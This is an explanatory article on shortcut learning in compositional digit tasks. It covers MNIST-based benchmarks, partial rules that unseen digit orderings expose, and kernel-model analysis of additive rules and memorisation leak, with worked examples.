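# Shortcut learning in compositional digit tasks: when networks score well by learning partial rules

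## Digit tasks, shortcuts and compositional generalisation

A compositional digit task is a machine learning problem in which every input contains several digits and the correct answer is a fixed function of which digits appear and where. Adding two handwritten digits is a simple example. Researchers train neural networks on these tasks to find out whether the networks learn the function used to label the data (the intended rule) or a narrower rule that agrees with it on the training examples, which machine learning researchers call a shortcut. For example, a network can reach a perfect training score by using only one of the positions, and then fail on arrangements of digits that were absent from training. Linguists and philosophers of mind have debated the ability that such a network lacks, putting familiar parts together in unfamiliar ways, since the 1980s.

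### MNIST and inputs made of several digits

Most image versions of these tasks use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits that dates from 1994. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, in greyscale, and labelled from 0 to 9. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the images to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by 500 high school students. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed the two sources so that MNIST's training and test images would resemble each other.

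Reading a single MNIST digit is easy for a neural network. LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s, mislabelled about 0.8% of the test images when Yadav and Bottou retrained it. If such errors were independent, a network with that error rate would misread at least one digit in roughly 3% of four-digit inputs. When a network that reads digits this well gets most answers wrong on some set of four-digit inputs, misread digits cannot explain most of those errors.

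Digit tasks combine images in several ways. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used pairs of MNIST images labelled only with the sum of their digits. The baseline, an ordinary network, received the two images joined into one and classified them by sum, with 19 possible answers from 0 to 18. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) describes a version with three images stacked like the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph, again labelled with their sum.

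*Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) arranges four images of digits in a two-by-two block. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The benchmark also has a version without images, whose input is a row of eleven numbers from 0 to 9. The network receives these as tokens, discrete symbols that it converts into learned lists of numbers. The leftmost token is the pointer, and a pointer of 3 means that the answer is in the fifth position from the left.

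These tasks are useful because the designer knows the exact rule and can often list every combination of digits. The rule for addition or pointer retrieval fits on one line, whereas nobody can write down the exact rule that makes a photograph a photograph of a cat. Two positions allow 100 ordered pairs of digits and a two-by-two block allows 10,000 combinations, so a researcher can list them all, decide which ones the network will see, and check its answers on the rest. The handwriting still varies, but the 3.6 billion ordered pairs of MNIST training images fall under the same 100 pairs of digits. For long rows of tokens, the researcher still knows the exact rule but has to sample the inputs, since eleven positions allow 100 billion of them.

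In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) made the general case for artificial tasks. Results on natural language are hard to interpret, because a network may fail when its data contained too little that required a compositional solution, or succeed through heuristics or memorisation that can't be ruled out. An artificial task removes both doubts, but it is simpler than natural language.

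Three network designs recur in the experiments. A multilayer perceptron passes the whole input through successive layers, with each unit connected to every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it responds to a pen stroke in much the same way wherever the stroke appears. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to compute a representation of each token that draws on the others.

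### Training objectives and test sets

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a training objective: one score for how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual objective for classification is cross-entropy. Take $n$ examples, with inputs $x_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, and write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$. Then

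$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The score is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label for every example. Training accuracy, a coarser measure, is the share of training examples for which the network's most probable label is correct.

Every term in the sum concerns a training input, so two networks that give the same probabilities on those $n$ inputs get the same score, whatever they do elsewhere. Suppose a designer wants a network to add two digits, but the second digit is 0 in every training pair. Copying the first digit and adding the two digits then both give the right answer on every pair. The objective cannot distinguish the two rules, but a network that copies will answer 3 when the input is 3 and 4.

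A test set consists of examples that the network did not train on. The examples in an ordinary test set come from the same distribution as the training data, so it is a good check against memorisation, but it cannot expose the copying rule because its pairs also end in 0. A held-out test set contains examples of a kind that the designer deliberately kept out of training, such as certain combinations, orderings or positions. Zhang and colleagues built one for their two-by-two blocks, partly by never showing the digits 1, 2 and 3 at the top right during training, although those digits appeared elsewhere in the block. Two convolutional networks reached 100% training accuracy but failed on the held-out blocks. When no digit was missing from any position during training, the same two designs scored 100% on the ordinary test set.

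A standard theorem explains why ordinary test scores can be high for the wrong rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state it for an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its $n$ training examples. If the chosen rule $f$ takes $|f|$ bits to describe, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

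$$\frac{|f|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a rule of 100 bits and 10,000 training examples, the bound is about 0.7% at 95% confidence. The formula takes into account the rule's length and the number of examples, but not whether the rule is the intended one. Yang and colleagues point out that two rules can have equally good guarantees and still disagree on every input outside the training distribution.

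### Shortcuts among decision rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In their toy example, a small fully connected network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learns to classify by location. It does well on new pictures with the same layout but performs at chance when location no longer predicts category.

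The definition rests on a taxonomy of decision rules. It starts with all possible rules. Most are useless, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel. Some rules solve the training examples. Of these, some overfit and fail on the ordinary test set, as a list of training images and their labels would. The rules that also pass the ordinary test set include both the shortcuts and the intended solution, and only a test on systematically different data separates them. In the addition example, answering 7 to everything is useless, storing a list of training images and sums overfits, copying the first digit is a shortcut, and adding is the intended solution.

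People decide which solution counts as intended. Geirhos and colleagues note that shape, location and the number of white pixels all solve the star-and-moon problem, and that nothing in the training data identifies shape as the right choice. In a digit task, the designer has at least written down the intended rule. The definition still has a practical weakness, because a shortcut looks like the intended solution until somebody runs a test that the shortcut fails.

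Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut. Besides the definition from Geirhos and colleagues, they list two others. In the causal definition, a feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal. In the robustness definition, it is a shortcut if adversarial changes to the input can break it. Neither suits compositional digit tasks very well. The first digit of a sum helps determine the label, so a causal test would not classify the rule that copies it as a shortcut. Adversarial changes usually alter pixels, not the arrangement of digits.

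Li and colleagues propose their own definition. They take pairs of inputs on which two features conflict and measure which feature the network's errors follow more closely. This gives a number, but the definition is very broad. They prove that whenever a correct feature exists, any network with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut in this sense, so an ordinary misreading would count. Their Colored-MNIST example is more informative than the theorem. The task is to separate digits below 5 from the others, and colour is an easy cue. The network learned colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit category became dominant only later. Colour is not part of the task, so a designer can remove the cue by printing every digit in grey. Shortcuts in compositional digit tasks mostly use the digits themselves, which a designer cannot remove without removing the task.

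The usual explanation for why a network learns a shortcut when the intended rule fits equally well is that the shortcut is simpler. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. In their example, a learner must accept strings made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it trains on all strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings is right on the whole training set and can be shorter than a rule that compares the lengths of the blocks, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

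Real networks do not search for the shortest rule, so the argument applies to them only by analogy, though the analogy has some support. Geirhos and colleagues cite several studies in which stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in small random batches, favoured simple functions. They also say that cross-entropy tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Which functions are simple also depends on the network's design. Convolution makes location harder to use, which would have helped with the stars and moons but may get in the way in a pointer task, where position is part of the intended rule.

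### Compositional generalisation and systematicity

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known components. The idea comes from the study of language, where the principle of compositionality says that the meaning of a complex expression depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. By itself, the principle rules out almost nothing. Hupkes and colleagues point out that someone could treat every sentence as one indivisible part with its own meaning and still satisfy the principle.

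Systematicity is the more precise notion. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term in 1988, in a paper that argued against neural networks as models of the mind. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) defines it as the ability to recombine learned parts and rules into new compositions. In the classic example that Hupkes and colleagues repeat, a person who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Memorising whole phrases, however many, would not give someone this ability.

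Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks can be systematic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that they have become more compositional, partly through scale and partly through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks that put familiar inputs in new contexts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested a network trained by meta-learning and found that it could learn a new rule for repeating something two to eight times, but not one for repeating it nine times.

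Hupkes and colleagues think that whether a network is systematic is the wrong question, because any network that answers correctly on inputs outside its training set must have built those answers from parts and some way of combining them. They find it more useful to ask whether the network's parts and rules are the ones that underlie the data. A shortcut can be systematic too, since a network that is given two digits to add and always copies the first applies the same rule to every new pair, even though that rule is not addition.

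Researchers also distinguish some related abilities. Hupkes and colleagues use "productivity" for the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) treats relational generalisation, the ability to extend what one has learned about how items relate, as a special case of compositional generalisation. Relational generalisation matters for any digit task in which the answer depends on comparing digits.

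For digits, the known parts are the ten digits and the positions they can occupy. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) shows the benefit of treating them as parts. An ordinary network that decides on two images at once has to handle 100 combinations, whereas a component that recognises one digit at a time has only ten cases to learn. DeepProbLog uses such a component and leaves the addition to a hand-written logic program. It learned faster than the ordinary network and reached higher accuracy.

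Good scores on familiar inputs are poor evidence of compositional generalisation. In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026), a baseline network's reconstruction errors on MNIST images rose steadily when the tests required larger transformations than in training, or required transforming several digits at once. To test systematicity directly, Hupkes and colleagues require that the network has seen each of two parts in training, but never together. For a task that adds two digits, a designer can do this by removing 3 then 7 and 7 then 3 from training. The other 98 pairs stay, and they show 3 and 7 with every remaining digit in both positions. A network that has memorised an answer for each pair has no stored answer for 3 and 7 together, while one that identifies each digit and adds them will answer 10. Removing only 7 then 3 tests something different, because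 the network has seen the two digits together and only their order is new.

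## What a partial rule is, and which unseen orderings expose it

A partial rule gives the right answer on all or most training inputs but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. For example, if a designer removes every pair with the larger digit on the left from the training data of a two-digit task, a rule that gets all those pairs wrong can still have a perfect training score. If the designer removes only 7 then 3, the training data still contains many other such pairs, such as 8 then 2, which that rule would get wrong.

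To put this exactly, let $X$ be the set of all ordered digit combinations that a task allows, $D$ the combinations that appear in training, and $f$ the intended rule. A rule $g$ is partial if

$$g(x) = f(x)\ \text{for all or most } x \in D, \qquad g(x) \neq f(x)\ \text{for at least one } x \in X.$$

Conflict cases are the inputs on which $f$ and $g$ give different answers. Only a network's answers on these inputs can show which of the two rules it follows. "Most" has no fixed threshold.

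The definition covers only a network's answers, not its internal workings. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer whose activations contained the hidden variables behind its training data, although it failed to use them on unfamiliar combinations. Similarly, a network that always reports the right-hand digit may still represent the left-hand one accurately.

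### Three examples with two digits

These examples are illustrations, not experiments, and anyone can check them by counting. In the first, the task is to report the larger of two different digits. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, 45 are ascending, such as 3 then 7, and the other 45 are the same pairs reversed. The network is trained only on the ascending pairs. The rule "report the right-hand digit" scores 100% on those pairs but 0% on the reversed pairs, where the right-hand digit is smaller. Picking one of the two digits at random would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the network is following a definite rule rather than guessing.

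With fewer training pairs, more partial rules would fit. If training had only the nine pairs of neighbours, from 0 then 1 up to 8 then 9, "add one to the left-hand digit" would also get a perfect score, though it is right on only 9 of the full 45 pairs. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues likewise note that a network has more opportunities for shortcuts when it sees fewer combinations of objects and colours. Their extreme case is "fully correlated" data, in which, for example, each colour appears with only one kind of object.

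A partial rule can also fall short of a perfect training score. For example, if the question is "is the right-hand digit larger?" and all 90 pairs are in training, the rule "yes if the right-hand digit is 5 or more" is right on 70 pairs, or 78%, even though it ignores the left-hand digit. In 50 of the 90 pairs, one digit is between 0 and 4 and the other is between 5 and 9, and the rule gets all of these right. In the other 40, both digits are in the same half of the range, and the rule gets 20 right. No rule that uses only the right-hand digit does better, but a rule that gives each digit a score and adds the two scores can.

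In the third example, the partial rule ignores order. The target is now the right-hand digit minus the left-hand one, and training again shows only ascending pairs. For 3 then 7, the target and the absolute difference are both 4, and the two rules agree on every ascending pair. For 7 then 3, the target is −4, but the absolute difference is still 4. A network that learned the absolute difference would get the size right and the sign wrong on all 45 reversed pairs. Whether a network should ignore order depends on the task. In the larger-digit task, the intended rule ignores order and the partial rule depends on position.

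### Memorisation, underfitting and label noise

A network that has memorised the 45 ascending pairs has no stored answer for 7 then 3, whereas the partial rule gives 3. In practice the difference is less clear, because the memorising network still has to output something and may give an answer it learned for similar pairs.

Suppose the memorising network picks the most common answer among training pairs that share a digit in the same position. For 7 then 3, there are five such pairs. Three end in 3 and have the answer 3, and the other two start with 7 and have the answers 8 and 9. The network therefore answers 3, as the partial rule does. For 7 then 0, no training pair ends in 0, so the network's candidates are 8 and 9, while the partial rule gives 0. Testing only 7 then 3 would not distinguish memorising from the partial rule.

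Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, treat rule-based and exemplar-based generalization as two ends of a continuum. In their example, colour alone determines an object's name: green objects are "dax" and purple ones are "fep". The test object is a green circle. In one condition, the learner trains only on green and purple diamonds. In the other, it also trains on purple circles, so every circle it has seen is a "fep". A learner that goes by colour alone does equally well in both conditions, but one that goes by overall similarity does worse in the second, because the green circle has the same shape as some "fep" examples. In a simple numerical version of the task, a linear model showed no drop and a similarity-based method showed a large one. Neural networks fell in between, and larger networks behaved more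 like the similarity-based method.

Memorisation does not rule out composition either. In the task with three stacked digits from *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, low digits were common in training and 9s were rare. Some networks still did well on sums that included new images of 9, though another network design did much worse. The paper attributes the good results to memorised examples of 9, which those networks could apparently use in new sums.

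An underfitted network has not learned its training data well, perhaps because it is too small or has trained too briefly. The rule "report the right-hand digit" is clearly different, since it fits the ascending pairs perfectly. A network that follows the 78% rule has underfitted in the ordinary sense, but all 20 of its errors occur where both digits are in the same half of the range, and none occur in the other 50 pairs. A network that had only trained too little could make mistakes on any pair.

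Label noise means that some training labels are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong, a network can learn the intended rule and still score only 95%. In a digit task, the designer can rule out label noise by recomputing every label from the digits. All the labels in the three examples are correct.

### Four kinds of novelty

Whether a test exposes a partial rule depends on what is new about its inputs. The table lists four kinds of novelty for a network that may be relying on the right-hand digit. The last row is for a task with written instructions.

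| What is new | Training contains | Test input | Does it expose reliance on the right-hand digit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination of digits | Every ascending pair except 3 then 7 | 3 then 7 | No |
| The ordering of a familiar combination | 3 then 7, and other pairs with 7 on the left or 3 on the right | 7 then 3 | Yes |
| A digit's position | 9 on the right only | 9 then 3 | Yes |
| The operation | "Take the larger, then add one" and "take the smaller, then double", on ascending pairs | "Take the larger, then double", for 2 then 4 | No |

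Older classifications from the study of language use slightly different boundaries. Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words when each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this in sentences with embedded clauses. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training.

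Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a longer hierarchy, with separate levels for new positions, entirely new symbols and more deeply nested expressions. They thought some hierarchies were clearer and more useful than others, but did not think any one was the true one.

The lowest level of both schemes is too coarse for digit tasks because it groups new combinations with new orderings. In both cases, every part has already appeared in its position. Hadley's weak level covers "Mary loves John" after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", where only the order is new. It would also cover a sentence with two names that had never appeared together. But a network that has learned "report the right-hand digit" passes every test on new ascending combinations and fails every test on reversed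 ones. A designer who tested such a network on a randomly held-out fifth of the ascending pairs would see a perfect score and might conclude that the network can compare digits.

All 45 reversed pairs are new in order, but some also put a digit in an unfamiliar position. In ascending pairs, 9 never appears on the left and 0 never appears on the right. Nine reversed pairs have 9 on the left and nine have 0 on the right. Since 9 then 0 is counted twice, 17 pairs put a digit where the network has never seen it. The other 28 use only the digits 1 to 8 and are new only in order. If a network fails on all 45, part of the failure may come from the unfamiliar positions, so a designer should report results for the 17 and the 28 separately.

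Even the 28 pairs don't test order alone, because they also change how often digits appear on each side. The digit 8 is on the left in only one of the 45 training pairs, 8 then 9, but in seven of these 28. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found that such shifts matter well before a position is entirely new. Small transformers were trained to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, and their accuracy fell steadily as the test placed operations in positions where they had been rarer in training. A cleaner design would train on a mixture of ascending and descending pairs, with each digit equally common on both sides, and hold out one ordering of selected combinations. But the descending pairs in training would also contradict the rule "report the right-hand digit", so the network would be less likely to learn it.

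The training data also bear on the two groups differently. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) call two pieces of input functionally equivalent if both appear in at least $k$ of the same contexts in the training data and swapping them never changes the answer there. The "coverage" of a training set is every input that can be reached from a training input through such swaps. They trained transformers on artificial tasks with random lookup tables. Accuracy stayed at chance outside the coverage, and inside it the transformers learned inputs with more supporting contexts sooner.

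Chang and colleagues' definitions apply directly to the larger-digit task, although they did not study it. With $k = 1$, any two left-hand digits from 0 to 8 are equivalent, because the answer in ascending pairs is always the right-hand digit. To answer 7 then 3, a learner can swap the 7 for a 2 and recall that 2 then 3 gave 3. All 28 pairs that are new only in order are inside the coverage, and for each of them substitution gives the right-hand digit, which is wrong. The regularities in the training data therefore favour the partial rule on these pairs. The 17 pairs with a digit in a new position are outside the coverage, so substitution gives no answer for them.

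How a network handles a digit in a new position depends a great deal on how the designer encodes the digit. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) describes an early example from Gary Marcus in 2001, in which networks learned equality on even binary numbers but failed to extend it to odd ones. Even binary numbers all end in 0, so the networks had never seen a 1 in the last position. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) reports that a learner could not generalise outside its training set when each symbol had its own input unit, but could partly do so when symbols shared units.

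Niklasson and van Gelder trained a small network with shared units on logical inference, leaving out every formula with the symbol $s$ to the left of a connective. In all five runs, the network then handled the full set of 288 inferences without error. A separate network had already given $s$ a representation similar to those of the other symbols, so the result does not show that a network can succeed without such help.

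With new operations, the problem is that an unfamiliar instruction may compute a familiar function. "Swap the digits, then report the larger" always gives the same answer as "report the larger". Pruthi and colleagues found that such equivalences explained most of the apparent success of transformers trained only on final answers. When no test sequence computed the same function as a training sequence, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. They argue that benchmarks should define novelty by function, not wording. By that standard, "swap the digits, then subtract" is new to a network that has only subtracted without swapping, because swapping reverses the sign.

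### Whether the network has made a mistake

One could object that none of this is failure, because both rules fitted the training data and the network learned one of them, with nothing to indicate that the other was correct. If the designer had wanted the right-hand digit, the same network would be perfect, and one that had learned to report the larger digit would have failed.

The objection is right about the data. The 45 ascending pairs determine only their own 45 answers. If each reversed pair can have any of ten digits as its answer, then $10^{45}$ rules agree with the whole training set. If the answer must be one of the two input digits, there are still $2^{45}$ such rules, or about 35 trillion. Adding more images of the same pairs, even in varied handwriting, does not reduce these numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues state the general principle that data always underdetermine extrapolation.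 How a learner extrapolates depends on its inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues define as all the assumptions built into it.

The designer therefore has to add something, and the most direct option is more data. One reversed pair refutes "report the right-hand digit", but not "report the right-hand digit, except for 7 then 3". A learner that prefers short rules would probably drop position altogether, while one that generalizes by similarity might correct only a few similar pairs. Only training on all 90 pairs rules out every rival rule for which digit to report. Even then, the data may not determine the network's intermediate steps. The networks in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) learned sums and products of two digits from every digit combination, so missing combinations cannot explain any misidentified digits the paper reports.

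The designer also has to say what the network should do. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) recommend stating the expected behaviour explicitly, in what they call a contract, and running stress tests that can prove it false. The contract could be that swapping the digits never changes the answer in the larger-digit task and always reverses the sign in right minus left. The objection doesn't apply to a network that breaks such a contract, because the standard no longer depends on the training data.

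D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on the ordinary test set. They found evidence of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Networks that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, had nearly the same scores on the ordinary test but clearly different results on stress tests. By the same logic, two networks trained on the same ascending pairs could both score 100% while one reports the larger digit and the other the right-hand one, so a user could not rely on their scores to choose between them.

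Partial rules can also mislead researchers, who often treat a digit task as a test of some general ability. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology, in which experimenters showed animals a pair of items, such as two identical shapes, and had them pick another pair with the same relation. Some animals passed, which suggested they had the concept of "same". Later work found that some of them were only responding to how much the items in a set varied. A perfect score on ascending pairs would be equally weak evidence that a network can compare digits.

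Avoiding some shortcuts lowers ordinary accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, so a network that ignored them could have scored worse on the ordinary test set. The larger-digit task has no such trade-off, because the intended rule also gives the right answer for every ascending pair.

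## Rules that add up one score per digit

An additive rule gives each digit in each position a score and sums the scores. Some digit tasks have an additive intended rule. For example, to compute right minus left, the right-hand digit's score is its value, and the left-hand digit's score is its value with the sign reversed. The same scores determine whether the right-hand digit is larger, because their sum is above zero exactly when it is. Partial rules can also be additive. For example, "report the right-hand digit" gives every left-hand digit a score of zero.

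With two positions, 20 scores cover all 100 ordered pairs, so a learner that has seen every digit in both positions can answer for pairs it never saw in training. But under an additive rule, a 7 on the left contributes the same amount whatever digit is on the right, and many digit tasks don't work that way. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* that, on a new pair, a broad class of simple learners can only add up scores, even if they fit every training pair perfectly. They then tested how well this explains the behavior of ordinary neural networks.

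### Kernel models

The proof concerns kernel models, which answer by comparing a new input with the training inputs. A kernel model gives each training input $x_i$ a coefficient $a_i$, measures how similar the new input $x$ is to each $x_i$, and outputs

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} a_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

The function $K$, called the kernel, measures similarity. Training sets the coefficients and leaves $K$ alone.

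An equivalent description is closer to a neural network. The model turns each input into a fixed list of features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine those features into an output. Many sets of weights may fit the training data, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Real networks behave approximately like kernel models if they are very wide or start from large weights, because training then barely changes their internal features. This is the kernel, or lazy, regime. Networks that start from small weights change their features much more and are in the feature-learning, or rich, regime.

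Lippl and Stachenfeld study kernels that depend only on how many components two inputs share. They call a representation with such a kernel compositionally structured. For two-digit inputs, the kernel has three values: $\kappa_2$ when two inputs are identical, $\kappa_1$ when they match in one position, and $\kappa_0$ when they match in neither. A simple encoding with this property uses 20 units, ten for each position, and switches on one unit per position. If the kernel counts the active units two inputs share, the three values are 2, 1 and 0.

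With such a kernel, 3 then 7 is as similar to 3 then 8 as it is to 3 then 0, so the model cannot use the fact that 7 and 8 are neighbours. The orderings 3 then 7 and 7 then 3 match in neither position, so they are as dissimilar as two pairs with no digit in common. The restriction is deliberate, since it leaves shared parts as the only basis for generalisation. It is also less narrow than it looks, because if the input is compositionally structured, so are the features of an infinitely wide network with random weights, whatever its depth.

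### What the model can do with a new pair

For two digits, the proof takes a few lines. Write $z = (z_1, z_2)$ for the new pair and $z'$ for a training pair, and let square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The kernel then splits into four parts:

$$K(z, z') = \kappa_0 + \delta_1[z_1 = z_1'] + \delta_1[z_2 = z_2'] + \delta_{12}[z = z'],$$

where $\delta_1 = \kappa_1 - \kappa_0$ and $\delta_{12} = \kappa_2 - 2\kappa_1 + \kappa_0$. For identical pairs, all four parts count and add up to $\kappa_2$. For pairs that match in one position, two parts count and add up to $\kappa_1$.

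The model's output is the sum of these parts over all training pairs, each multiplied by its coefficient. The first part gives a constant. The second adds up the coefficients of training pairs with the same left-hand digit, so it depends only on $z_1$. Call it $f_1(z_1)$. The third is a score for the right-hand digit, $f_2(z_2)$. The fourth, $f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$, is zero unless the exact pair was in training. If the constant is absorbed into one of the scores, then

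$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)\ \text{on a training pair}, \qquad f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)\ \text{on a new pair}.$$

Theorem 4.2 extends this to any number of positions. Let $J$ be a set of positions and $z_J$ the digits that the input has there. Then

$$f(x) = \sum_{J \in \mathrm{Conj}(z \mid Z^{\mathrm{train}})} f_J(z_J),$$

where the sum includes only those sets $J$ whose digits appeared together, in those positions, in at least one training input. Lippl and Stachenfeld call such a function conjunction-wise additive. If a new four-digit input starts with 3 and 7, for example, and some training input also started with 3 and 7, the model can use a score for that combination as well as one for each digit.

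The pair-specific term $f_{12}$ lets a kernel model fit any consistent labels on its training pairs, as long as its features respond to pairs. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the model can handle new pairs. It can do so only if the intended rule is additive on those pairs.

A rule that adds one score per digit satisfies $f(a,b) + f(c,d) = f(a,d) + f(c,b)$, because both sides contain the same four scores. Reporting the larger digit isn't additive, since the answers for 1 then 2 and 3 then 4 sum to 6, while those for 1 then 4 and 3 then 2 sum to 7. Multiplication isn't additive either. Yes-or-no questions have a looser requirement, because the sum of the scores only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Such a sum can answer "Are both digits above 4?" but not "Is exactly one of them above 4?" Deciding whether two items are equal has the same structure as the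 second question, whereas ranking them only requires subtraction, which is additive.

The larger-digit task with ascending training pairs, from the previous section, shows how this affects unseen orderings. Suppose a kernel model with the simple 20-unit encoding is trained to output the larger digit as a number. Its features don't respond to pairs, so it must fit all 45 ascending pairs with additive scores. This requires giving every left-hand digit from 0 to 8 the same score $c$ and every right-hand digit $b$ the score $b - c$. On 7 then 3, the sum is 3. The model therefore outputs exactly the right-hand digit on all 28 reversed pairs that are new only in order.

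The model behaves differently on the 17 pairs with a digit in an unfamiliar position. A 9 never appeared on the left during training, so its weight in that position stays at zero. The preference for small weights sets $c$ to 2.5, and the model outputs 0.5 for a 9 followed by a 3, which is neither digit.

### Memorisation leak

A kernel model can give wrong answers even when the intended rule is additive. If $f_{12}$ contributes part of the output on training pairs, that part is missing on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

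The effect is easy to work out by hand in a small illustration (it isn't one of their experiments). Each position holds 0 or 1, and the target is the sum of the digits minus 1. The training set contains (0,0) with target −1, and (0,1) and (1,0) with target 0. The held-out pair is (1,1), whose correct value is 1. Let the kernel be 1 for identical pairs, $s$ for pairs that share one digit in the same position, and 0 for pairs that share none. An exact fit to the training set requires

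$$a_{00} + s\,a_{01} + s\,a_{10} = -1, \qquad s\,a_{00} + a_{01} = 0, \qquad s\,a_{00} + a_{10} = 0.$$

The solution is $a_{00} = -1/(1-2s^2)$ and $a_{01} = a_{10} = s/(1-2s^2)$. The new pair (1,1) has similarity $s$ to both (0,1) and (1,0) and similarity 0 to (0,0), so the prediction is

$$f(1,1) = s\,a_{01} + s\,a_{10} = \frac{2s^2}{1-2s^2}.$$

At $s = 0.5$ the prediction is 1, which is correct. At $s = 0.4$ it is only 0.47, although the model still fits all three training targets exactly.

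Each output can be split into one score per digit plus a pair-specific term, $f_{12}$. At $s = 0.5$, each 0 scores −0.5, each 1 scores 0.5, and $f_{12}$ is zero for every pair. At $s = 0.4$, each 0 scores about −0.35 and each 1 about 0.24. For the pair (0,0), the digit scores add up to −0.71, and $f_{12}$ adds −0.29, which brings the output to −1. For (1,1), $f_{12}$ is zero, so the output is the sum of two digit scores that are too small.

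The model doesn't need the pair-specific term, but uses it because training favors small weights. One weight of 1 has a square of 1, whereas two weights of 0.5 produce the same output with squares that sum to 0.5. Whenever some features respond to whole pairs, spreading part of the answer onto them lowers the sum of squared weights.

Lippl and Stachenfeld measure how strongly the features encode single digits with a quantity they call salience. For two positions it is

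$$S = \frac{\kappa_1 - \kappa_0}{\kappa_2 - \kappa_0},$$

which equals $s$ in the illustration. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when the features encode only single digits. The remainder, $1 - 2S$, is the salience of the pair. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* puts the pair's share at about 0.15 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. That corresponds to $S = 0.425$ and a prediction of 0.57 in the illustration. In random ReLU networks, the pair's share approaches 1 as layers are added without limit. Such a model is effectively a lookup table.

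For addition, there is a general formula for the leak. Suppose each item has a hidden value and the target is the sum of two values. Choose $p$ of the items and train on every pair that contains at least one of them. If the hidden values average zero, both over all items and over the chosen ones, the prediction for every other pair is the correct sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

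With $S = 0.4$, the factor is 0.67 for one chosen item, 0.80 for two, 0.86 for three and 0.89 for four. If the items have the values −4 to 4 and the only chosen item is 0, the training set has 17 of the 81 pairs. The model's output for 3 and 4 is then about 4.7 instead of 7. The factor depends only on $p$ and $S$, so it is the same whether the new values lie between those of the chosen items or beyond them, although people usually expect extrapolation to be harder.

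Whether such a leak counts as failure depends on the scoring. Multiplying every sum by 0.67 preserves the signs and order of the answers, so the model would still correctly identify which sums are positive, but it would get nearly every exact total wrong.

### Shortcut bias

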